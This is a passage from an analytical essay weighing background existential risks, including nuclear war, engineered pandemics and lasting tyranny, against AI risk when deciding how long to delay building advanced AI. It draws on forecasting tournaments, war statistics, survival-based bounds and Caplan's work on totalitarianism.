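where m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still for a month. At the start of the period, Gan's figures give 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Gan leaves out dangers unrelated to AI, but it is easy to add them. At 50% per century they come to about 0.0006 a month, which lowers the value of the delay by half of one percent. The AI systems already in use are about four times as dangerous in that month as everything in Alexander's baseline. By month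 16 the current system has become so dangerous, and so little hazard lies ahead, that a pause with the usual amount of safety research no longer pays.

If Gan's figures are about right, disputes over the background risk can hardly affect decisions about a pause of a few months. But the figures come from one group's illustrative judgement and from Gan's reading of it as a pause. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, and if the research doesn't reduce it at all, a pause in this setting only adds to the danger.

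### Why states and companies accept more risk

The hazard rate in Binder's formula is the rate at which humanity might be destroyed. Most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or that of their country and its ideals, and many events could destroy a country without ending humanity. Binder suggests that a government threatened by nuclear war might use a hazard near 1% a year even in fairly peaceful times. With safety progress of 10% a year, that government would accept an AI risk of 9%, while a decision-maker who used a hazard of 0.1% a year for humanity as a whole would accept 1% and launch 22 years later. If AI risk is 20% today and humanity's true background hazard is 0.1% a year, the earlier launch lowers humanity's chance of reaching safety from 96% to 90%.

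We can apply the same formula to a company that fears its competitors. If its managers regard being overtaken as ruin and put the chance of it at about 10% a year, they will accept an AI risk of 50%. Few managers would admit to treating commercial failure as equivalent to death, but the example shows how a race can raise the AI risk that managers will accept even if the dangers facing humanity stay the same.

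Besides the contest for commercial leadership, companies have another reason to hurry: each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the extra hazard its speed creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates how much these two incentives contribute to the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and following a common rule. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference if racing at full speed carries a 75% risk, and 44% if it carries a 25% risk. The rest comes from the hazard that companies impose on others. Gan finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their discoveries at once, because none could get ahead.

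Self-interest can favour caution too. In the running example, even the government that would accept a 9% risk wants to wait when AI risk is 20%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that pausing becomes a rival state's best response once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold, which depends on the capability gap between the states. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that firms always race when risk is low enough and they discount the future heavily enough, because each can secure the profits of racing whatever its rival does. They can cooperate on a slower pace only at higher risk. The dangerous range therefore lies in the middle, where the risk is low enough for a state or company to accept but too high for humanity.

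Binder concludes from this that publishing a safety technique might increase existential risk if it brings AI risk below the level that a selfish government will accept but not below the level that humanity should. Suppose a technique lowers AI risk from 12% to 6%. A government with a limit of 9% would now launch, creating a 6% risk that the world might have avoided. But if AI risk is falling by 10% a year anyway, the same government would have launched within three years at 9%, so the technique makes the world safer. Binder's conclusion therefore requires something more, such as a treaty that would have stopped the government in the meantime.

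### If nobody knows the hazard rate

Estimates of the background hazard differ by a factor of ten or more, so a careful analyst will want to use several at once. Suppose that the hazard is either 1% or 0.01% a year, with equal odds. It is tempting to average the two and use 0.505% throughout, but the right quantity to average is the chance of survival:

S(t) = ½ exp(−0.01t) + ½ exp(−0.0001t).

Over ten years this is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.49% a year, very close to the mean. Over a century the chance of survival is 68%, equivalent to about 0.39% a year, and over a thousand years the effective rate is only 0.08%. The effective rate falls even though the world does not become safer in either case. Humanity would probably not last for centuries if the hazard were 1% a year, so long survival is evidence for the lower rate. People who survive the first century should lower their probability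 of living in the dangerous world from 50% to 27%.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) restates a general form of this result, which Sozou published in 1998. If the possible hazard rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving t years is 1/(1 + kt), which falls much more slowly than an exponential curve in the long run. For the very distant future, only the lowest possible rate matters. The economist Martin Weitzman found the same for discount rates, and *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) extends his result.

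A decision about delay depends mostly on the near future, where the higher rate has more influence. In the running example, the best wait would be 8 years if the hazard were known to be 1% a year, and 53 years if it were known to be 0.01%. If the two rates are equally likely, the best wait is about 15 years. An analyst who used the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 0.1% a year, would wait 30 years, twice as long as the evidence justifies. Nearly all the expected loss during the delay comes from the possibility that the hazard is 1%, and using 0.1% leaves out most of that loss.

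The choice between launching now and never launching depends on the low end of the range of possible background hazards. If there is a 10% chance that the background hazard is zero, a world that never builds advanced AI has at least a 10% chance of surviving indefinitely, however dangerous the other possibilities are. Never launching would then be better than a launch with a 95% risk of extinction. The same uncertainty that can justify a shorter delay can therefore also strengthen the case for never building advanced AI.

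Uncertainty about the hazard, λ, may also be correlated with uncertainty about safety progress, γ, because governments that are good at preventing wars and controlling pathogens may also be good at making AI safe. In a well-governed world, λ would then be low and γ high, which both lower the acceptable AI risk, while in a badly governed world both would raise it.

### When biology leaves little for AI to add

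In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos argues that a high background risk is a reason to worry less about AI. A mind can destroy civilization only by using something else, such as nuclear weapons or engineered microbes, and people already control these. In his view, a hostile superintelligence would add one more member to the group that can end civilization. His figures include the collapse of civilization as well as extinction, so they cover more than existential catastrophe.

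If N people or machines each have a probability P of ending civilization in a given year, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having ended is

ln(0.5)/[N ln(1 − P)],

or roughly 0.69/(NP) years. With 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to do it, and a one-in-a-million chance per year for each, this is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same one-in-a-million chance shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists the figure is 23 years, and the superintelligence takes away less than seven hours. The loss shrinks with the square of N.

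This result depends on treating a superintelligence as no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a murderous superintelligence with a 5% chance per year of ending civilization, and calculates that this would equal giving 50,000 more people the means to do so. In his world of 3,000 biologists, that would cut the 231 years to about 13. But he argues that a world with 50,000 such people is more likely than a murderous superintelligence and would arrive sooner.

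His argument from a ceiling on total risk is sounder. If people have a 99% chance of ending civilization within 20 years, AI can add at most one percentage point to that risk. The effect is smaller at more moderate baselines. Alexander's baseline is a 50% chance of surviving a century. If AI carried a 20% risk and did nothing to reduce the other dangers, it would lower that chance to 40%, a loss of ten points, compared with twenty if there were no other dangers.

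Sotos concludes that society should spend its resources on controlling biotechnology before it worries about superintelligence. Under Binder's formula, the same danger is a reason to launch a superintelligence sooner. With AI risk at 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, humanity should launch at once if the background hazard exceeds 2.5% a year, which Sotos's method produces with 25,000 capable biologists. They differ because Binder assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end the biological danger, while Sotos dismisses the plan of building one for protection as "the pinnacle of hubris".

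A third option is to lower background risk directly. In the running example, reducing it from 50% to one in fifteen per century raises the best achievable chance of reaching safety from 86.5% to 97.0%. That is a larger gain than comes from choosing the best launch date when background risk is 50%. Lowering background risk also gives researchers more time, which is partly why McAleese recommends work on other existential risks. People who disagree about how fast to build AI can all support better defences against engineered disease.

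The weak point in Sotos's case is his estimate of the danger. He counts about 180,000 people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He calculates that if each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a civilization-ending plague, civilization would have a median lifetime of 3.8 years. Under Binder's formula, an AI risk of 64% would then be acceptable. But if that hazard had applied since the end of 2015, civilization would have had about a 14% chance of lasting until the end of 2026. Writing papers on genetics is also a poor measure of the ability to build and release a microbe that could cause such a plague, and Sotos calls this part of his analysis speculative. He also has no data for the one-in-a-million figure, and the hazard is proportional to it.

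## How likely are war or engineered disease to end civilization?

Sotos had no data on how often a trained biologist would try to end civilization, and most other estimates of background risk also rest on little evidence. No war or disease has come close to killing everyone, so researchers can't calculate a rate from past cases. They have instead asked forecasters and experts for their judgement, or extrapolated from smaller disasters. The forecasters and experts mostly put the chance that nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity this century at a few percent, and the chance that they cause extinction at well below 1%. Estimates of the extinction risk from engineered disease differ by a factor of about 300.

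### Judgements about a whole century

The philosopher John Leslie, in *The End of the World* (1996), put the risk of human extinction over the next five centuries at 30%. If the hazard is constant, that is 0.07% a year, the same rate implied by Ord's one in fifteen, although Leslie counted every cause of extinction, including future machines. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century* (2003), gave present civilization no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. Rees's figure resembles Alexander's and is ambiguous in the same way, since a civilization can fall without the species dying out.

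Ord's estimates are more useful here because he gives one for each cause. In the table he discussed with 80,000 Hours, the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years is one in 1,000 for nuclear war, one in 10,000 for natural pandemics and one in 30 for engineered ones. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (Michael Aird, 2020) draws attention to two other large entries, one in 30 for unforeseen dangers of human origin and one in 50 for a mixed group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology. The causes other than AI add up to about 9%. Rounding makes this higher than the one in fifteen left after subtracting AI from the total. War and disease make up only 3.4 percentage points of the 9%, and more than half comes from the unforeseen and mixed groups.

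Ord separates these numbers from the scientific ones in his book. Astronomers can say how often a ten-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth, but whether people would survive the impact is a matter of judgement, as is nearly everything about engineered disease. He rates engineered pandemics far above natural ones mainly because evolution doesn't favour germs that kill all their hosts, while a weapon designer or a murderous cult might try to make one. He expects most of the danger to come from small groups, because students can soon use techniques that once required a Nobel-winning scientist. When asked whether he had held back details of the worst possibilities, he answered "Quite a lot". The caution is sensible, but it means readers can't check the largest item in his estimate for war and disease.

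He also says that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, so the risk from engineered pandemics could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Aird finds even this range surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and thinks it may be appropriate to be uncertain about the order of magnitude.

Ord's total of one in six assumes that people will notice the dangers and respond to them. If they mostly carried on as now, he would say one in three. Someone whose baseline is a badly governed world should start from the higher figure. If the risk from causes other than AI doubles along with the total, it comes to about 13% per century. Ord reached his 10% estimate for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. Anyone deciding whether to build such a system has to assume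 that it will exist, so the AI risk to compare with the background is 20%.

### What forecasters and experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Participants forecast individually, exchanged arguments in teams and then revised their forecasts. The institute offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100.

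The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the biological ones from Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the totals from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Ord's figures, included for comparison, are for existential catastrophe over a hundred years.

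| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | – |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% | – |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, including AI | 9% | 20% | – |
| Extinction from any cause, including AI | 1% | 6% | 17% |

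The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe and seven for nuclear extinction. The institute suggests they may disagree less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would.

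Forecasters also disagreed about which base rate to use. Most put the past rate of nuclear catastrophes at zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years. One team reported that this choice alone could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters who gave more weight to near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, tended to give higher estimates, but they had to guess how close each incident had come to war.

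The biological forecasts rest on less discussion because the organizers feared that debating how a pathogen could kill everyone might produce usable instructions. They instead asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens in separate surveys, without arguments. Fourteen biology experts answered the survey before the tournament and seven answered the one afterwards, which is the source of the medians in the table. The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, yet their figure for extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times that of the superforecasters, who expected a few tenths of such an attack. Williams suggests that one or both groups may have failed to connect their overall estimates with the particular ways a disaster could happen.

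*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after months of argument, neither group had materially moved the other. The experts may not represent their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Question wording can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. One of its employees thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, but nobody had tested that.

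The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-range questions that resolved by mid-2025. It finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so the general record gives no reason to prefer the lower estimates. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance that language models would reach the score they later achieved on a mathematics test, while experts had given 21.4%.

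The AI risk worth accepting depends on which of these estimates is used. Adding the medians for extinction from nuclear weapons and from natural and engineered pathogens gives roughly 0.09% by 2100 for superforecasters and 1.6% for experts. With safety progress of 10% a year, Binder's formula gives an acceptable AI risk of about 0.01% for the first total and 0.2% for the second. Ord's 3.4% gives about 0.35%. All three results are far below the 6.5% that follows from Alexander's baseline. If AI risk were 20% today, someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait decades for a safer launch under any of the three.

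### Nuclear war by 2045

The institute later studied nuclear weapons alone, with many more nuclear experts than the tournament had. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, who spent a median of nine hours on two questionnaires. The median expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Spread evenly over the period, these are about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. But ten million people are only about one in 800 of those alive, so this threshold is about eighty times lower than the tournament's.

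Earlier surveys also asked about different events, which explains part of the spread in their answers. In 1997, eleven nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. In 2005, 79 security specialists surveyed by Senator Richard Lugar gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but this counts only slightly against the specialists, because an event with a 20% chance should fail to happen four times out of five.

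These forecasts depend heavily on what governments do, so part of the estimated nuclear risk reflects expected misgovernance. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, while fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. The experts thought six policies together would halve the risk, including a secure network for leaders to talk in a crisis and reviews of how each country might launch by mistake. They gave the crisis network only a 15% chance of adoption, or 25% if somebody spent $500 million promoting it.

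Ord thinks the danger of nuclear war has grown since he wrote his book. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, and a collapse in funding for arms control work. He had kept his nuclear estimate low partly because scientists knew of no way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction. If the arsenals grow a great deal, that reason weakens.

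### What past wars can show

There have been many more wars than nuclear attacks, which makes it easier to look for a trend. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over the centuries. War deaths have fallen steeply since 1945 as a share of world population, and the great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War. Pinker credits democracy, trade and international organizations, among other causes. If these have made large wars less likely, a baseline projected from the early twentieth century overstates the risk of such wars.

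His critics reply that a few decades of peace prove little, because a small number of enormous wars cause most of the deaths. Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For wars above about 7,000 battle deaths, he found that the chance of a war killing at least x combatants is roughly proportional to

x^(−0.53).

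A war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed and found that they often contained quiet periods like the one since 1945. The current peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

With a pattern like Clauset's, the average death toll of past wars is a poor guide to the toll of the next one. Taken literally, his formula gives an infinite average, though no war can kill more people than exist. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) built that limit into their analysis of two thousand years of conflict. They concluded that the expected toll of large wars is well above the average of those on record, and they found no trend in the time between them. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller found that states began resorting to force less often at the end of the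 Cold War, but he found no decline in how far the fighting escalated once it started.

Pinker replied to Taleb that his book had discussed these extreme wars at length, and that he had described a decline without promising that it would last. He also has some statistical support from Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020), who looked at battle deaths in wars of every size, instead of only the largest, and found evidence of a change for the better, most likely around 1950. Clauset's result doesn't rule this out, because there are so few great wars on record that his test could easily miss a real fall in the danger for a century. Someone who already finds Pinker's causes convincing can reasonably use a lower hazard, but the data aren't strong enough to show that everyone should.

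Neither side can draw conclusions about extinction from these data. The Second World War, the deadliest on record, killed about 3% of the people then alive. Clauset extended his curve to a war with a billion battle deaths and got a median wait of about 1,300 years, or roughly 5% per century if the risk is constant over time. This matches Ord's estimate for full-scale nuclear war, but that may be a coincidence, because the calculation extends the curve some sixty times beyond the largest war in the data. The blogger titotal raises the same problem for existential risk in general in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, arguing that the empirical data are mostly unreliable at the extremes, which are the cases that matter.

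### What survival so far can show

For natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, humanity's long survival sets a useful limit. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume a constant hazard μ over the t years that humanity has lasted. They then ask how high μ could be before humanity's survival became implausible. If we reject any hazard under which the chance of having survived so long is below a tenth, then

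exp(−μt) = 0.1, so μ = 2.3/t.

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which gives an upper limit of one in 87,000 on the yearly chance of extinction. Using the roughly two-million-year record of our genus, *Homo*, lowers the limit to one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% per century. For near certainty, we can reject only extinction rates that would make survival for this long a one-in-a-million event. The limit from the 200,000-year record is then one in 14,000 a year.

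This limit covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. Nuclear weapons have existed for just 81 of those 200,000 years, so we can't judge their risk from our ancestors' survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a rough example of how much larger the new dangers could be. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit. Some dangers are partly natural and partly human-made, such as a new disease that air travellers carry around the world.

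The record since 1945 is too short to be strong evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Some tournament forecasters used the rule of three: if an event hasn't happened in n years, its yearly chance is probably below 3/n. After 81 years, that gives an upper bound of 3.7% a year, which is higher than any of the estimates above. The chance of avoiding a large nuclear war until now would have been 44% if the true risk were 1% a year, and 96% if it were 0.05%. The record is therefore only about two-to-one evidence for the lower rate.

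Any record of survival is also subject to an observation selection effect. Nobody can look back on a history in which everyone died, so everyone who checks the record will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called the hidden part of history an "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate the rate of the worst catastrophes. If scientists could appear only after 200,000 years of human life, all scientists would find at least 200,000 years of survival behind them and could infer nothing about the risk of extinction from the length of the record.

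Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the effect is small unless science develops on an almost fixed timetable. Suppose a lineage takes a million years on average to become able to study its own past, depending partly on luck, but usually goes extinct within a thousand. The few that succeed will have done so unusually fast, so their scientists will find a record of about a thousand years. A record of 200,000 years would still be strong evidence of safety. In their simplest model, even an extremely slow average path to science raises the limits by less than a factor of two. They consider a fixed timetable implausible because signs of modern behaviour, such as artwork, appear in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they become widespread in Europe. The extinction rates of other mammals, which hardly depend on whether humans became scientists, also fit their limits.

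Other critics reject the selection argument itself. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas denies that our inability to observe our own extinction biases the record. This is easier to accept given Leslie's story of a prisoner who survives because fifty marksmen all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but it would be odd to dismiss it for that reason. More likely, the marksmen meant to miss. Survival can similarly be evidence of safety, even though only survivors can consider it.

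For nuclear war, the selection effect would be weak in any case. If fewer than one in ten nuclear catastrophes would cause extinction, as the tournament medians suggest, people would survive to record most of them. The absence of one since 1945 is therefore real but limited evidence about how likely such a catastrophe is.

### When a catastrophe is permanent

Most of the disasters in these estimates would leave survivors. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled the famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia and found that more than five billion people could die. Even then, more than a billion people would still be alive, about as many as in 1800. Ord told 80,000 Hours that current nuclear winter researchers don't suggest it would cause extinction. He found it hard to see why industrial society would end in New Zealand, which is a poor target, lies far from the likely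 fighting and could get some of its food from the sea. He still allows for effects that nobody has thought of, since nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter.

He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%, which multiply to his estimate of one in 1,000. Suppose nuclear war is the only background danger in the example where AI risk is 20% today and safety progress is 10% a year. If any full-scale war counts as the end, the hazard is 0.051% a year, the acceptable AI risk is 0.5% and the best wait is 37 years. If only unrecoverable wars count, the hazard is 0.001% a year, the acceptable AI risk is 0.01% and the best wait is 76 years. Excluding recoverable wars therefore cuts the baseline to a fiftieth and roughly doubles the wait. Someone who cares mainly about people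 alive now should include those wars, because they would kill many of those people even if civilization later recovered.

The 2% depends on how likely civilization would be to recover from a global collapse. Ord reports that some people put that chance at 99.9% and others at 10%. Optimists can point out that survivors would inherit knowledge that people in 1800 lacked, while pessimists worry that the easily reached coal and oil is gone, which would make a second industrial revolution harder to start.

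The long record of human survival suggests that small bands of hunters can last for thousands of centuries, but it doesn't settle the risk to civilization, because cities and writing have existed for only about fifty. By the rule of thumb that Ord uses, surviving those fifty centuries shows only that the risk to civilization is below about 2% per century, and surviving the couple of centuries since the industrial revolution shows only that it is below about 50%. The Black Death offers some encouragement about disease. It killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, but Europe kept its towns, farming and learning.

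An engineered disease could be harder to recover from than a war. It would leave buildings and machines intact, but its makers might design it to reach everybody, including people in New Zealand. The tournament's expert medians reflect this, with extinction a third as likely as catastrophe for an engineered pathogen but only about a fourteenth as likely for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters saw no such difference, and their medians put extinction at less than a fiftieth as likely as catastrophe in both cases. Most of the disagreement over how much war and disease threaten humanity's survival is therefore about biology, particularly whether anyone could make a germ that leaves no viable group of survivors.

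### How much AI the estimates already contain

A baseline for a world without advanced AI should leave out the wars and plagues that AI would help to cause, or an analyst will count them twice. The natural-risk limit and the war statistics exclude them because both come from a time before advanced AI existed, but the risk estimates of people living today mostly do not. Ord gives a separate estimate for AI that escapes control, but his other estimates describe a century in which advanced AI has an even chance of arriving. Aird points out that Ord's AI estimate may or may not include systems that upset the nuclear balance. Ord treats language models that help terrorists make pathogens as adding to pandemic risk, so at least some of the harm from AI falls under disease in his scheme.

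Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance of each outcome, whatever led to it. The nuclear forecasters listed the effect of advanced AI among their uncertainties, and Williams suggests that the biology experts may have been thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose. The questions in the study of nuclear war by 2045 likewise covered deaths from nuclear weapons without excluding wars that AI helps to start. None of these surveys includes an estimate of how much lower the answers would be without AI.

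A 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, tried to isolate AI's share of the risk for smaller disasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. With strong safeguards, the estimate fell to about 0.4%. Using 1.5% as the baseline for a world without such AI would therefore overstate the risk fivefold.

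## How likely are lasting tyranny and stagnation, and how bad would they be?

War and engineered disease count against a world without advanced AI because they would kill people. Tyranny and stagnation are harder to weigh because most people survive them and most countries eventually recover. Alexander's forecast of decline combined them with extinction in a single 50% estimate. To separate them from extinction, an analyst has to estimate how likely the bad period is to begin, how likely it is to last, and how much of humanity's future it would destroy.

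### The record of national governments

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks scholars and other country experts to rate political institutions around the world. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections, the freedoms they depend on, the rule of law, civil liberties and limits on executive power. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Forty-four countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005.

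The average level of democracy is 10% below its peak and back to where it was in 1995 when countries are weighted equally. Weighting by population instead puts it 30% below its peak and back to its 1978 level, partly because India now counts as an autocracy. Nord and colleagues also list 21 countries that are too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to classify with confidence, so the number of autocracies could be from 84 to 105.

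Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* measures the rights that people enjoy in practice, so an insurgent army can lower a country's score as much as its government can. Each of 195 countries and 13 territories gets 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, for a maximum of 100. In 2025 scores fell in 54 countries and rose in 35, the twentieth year in a row with more declines than gains. According to the press release, *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025*, 21% of people live in countries rated Free, compared with 46% two decades earlier.

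The two indices show the same trend, but neither measures the probability of a permanent world tyranny. V-Dem's share of people living in autocracies rose by 24 percentage points in 20 years, and would reach 100% in about 2047 if it kept rising at that rate. Even then, people would live under dozens of rival governments, any of which might fall or liberalize. A permanent world tyranny requires one regime, or a few similar ones, to control nearly everybody and never lose that control.

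The indices do offer mildly reassuring evidence about persistence. Of the countries that Freedom House rated Not Free in 2005, 71% have remained so. If the same proportion stayed Not Free in every later period of 20 years, about one in 27 million would stay Not Free for a thousand years. Nord and colleagues find that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratize succeed. In an analysis reported by Re: Russia, Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, observes that the present wave of autocracy is slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent and less consolidated. Nicolás Maduro and Ali Khamenei had lost power by March 2026, as HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026) notes, although a regime can outlive its ruler.

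All of this evidence comes from a world in which autocracies have freer neighbours, so it may be of little use in predicting what would happen if they had none.

### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan considered that second kind of world in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). By totalitarian rule he means an attempt to remake how people live and think, usually through mass terror. Ordinary authoritarian government is less ambitious and has often lasted a long time, but the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are inherently short-lived or whether these ones ended early by luck.

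Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died. Caplan thinks changes in leadership were decisive in ending their systems, and he rejects the common view that the systems ended because they worked so badly. Communist rule was very secure while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatized Chinese farming, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms.

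These successors could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and senior officials saw more of the outside world than anyone else. A regime can protect its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its rivals can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian state with free neighbours therefore has to choose between letting its elite lose faith in the system and becoming weak.

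A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours to envy or fear, so it could stagnate in safety. Caplan argues that stagnation might even help the regime survive, because officials would find it easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes are a threat. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable, though one state might break up and part of it might liberalize.

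New technology could also solve the succession problem. Caplan doubts that better surveillance would add much, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the later Soviet Union in fear. He thinks the main danger to a totalitarian party is that a secret sceptic will rise to lead it. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify such sceptics, and life extension might keep a dictator in office indefinitely. None of these technologies requires advanced AI, so Caplan's argument can apply to a world without it.

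Caplan gives a 5% probability to a totalitarian world government that emerges within the next thousand years and lasts for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. Ignoring the cases in between, the three figures are consistent if the chance of a single world government is about one in five. Spread evenly over a thousand years, 5% is about 0.5% per century. This century's share should be smaller, because Caplan expected world government to emerge gradually over several centuries.

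Little historical evidence supports the estimate, and Caplan concedes that the collapse of the Soviet bloc amounts to roughly one observation. When he posted a summary of the argument on the economics site Econlib (2005), one reader cited ancient Egypt as a despotism that lasted for thousands of years without much outside pressure. Another countered that a world government would have no foreign enemy to blame, and so would lack the usual excuse for emergency powers. That is a good point, and Orwell thought that constant war helped his three tyrannies survive. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect against tyranny better than today's system of states. Caplan answered that a world government would almost certainly begin democratically, and that the danger lies in what it might later become.

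Caplan was especially worried that fear of some other catastrophe would lead people to create one. This worry bears on any plan to ban advanced AI worldwide. If a treaty among today's countries is enough to enforce the ban, his figure of 0.1% is the relevant one. If the ban requires a world government, the figure is closer to 25%, and its supporters have to add part of that to the risk of the world without AI. However, Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously.

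80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reaches a lower estimate, about 0.3% over roughly the next century, by multiplying three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody then tries to impose it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. In an earlier version of the page, 80,000 Hours called Caplan's 5% much too high because most long-lasting tyrannies would still end eventually. The organisation also believes that most plausible routes to permanent tyranny, and possibly all of them, depend on advanced AI, so 0.3% is too high for a world without it.

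### When a tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe

Permanent world tyranny is one form of what Ord calls unrecoverable dystopia, a world "with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". The EA Forum's summary of his scheme divides these dystopias into those that nobody wants, those that some people want, such as world tyranny, and those that most people want. One of Ord's examples of the last group is a society that gives up all further technological progress, which counts as a dystopia because some natural disaster would eventually destroy it.

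A dystopia can be an existential catastrophe even if it ends. By Ord's test, which 80,000 Hours quotes, it was one if humanity emerges much more likely than before to collapse or die out, and has lost nearly all chance of a good future. If all of humanity's chances are still open, it was a dark age. A thousand-year tyranny could therefore be either, depending on whether the survivors can rebuild free institutions and whether anything irreplaceable has been lost.

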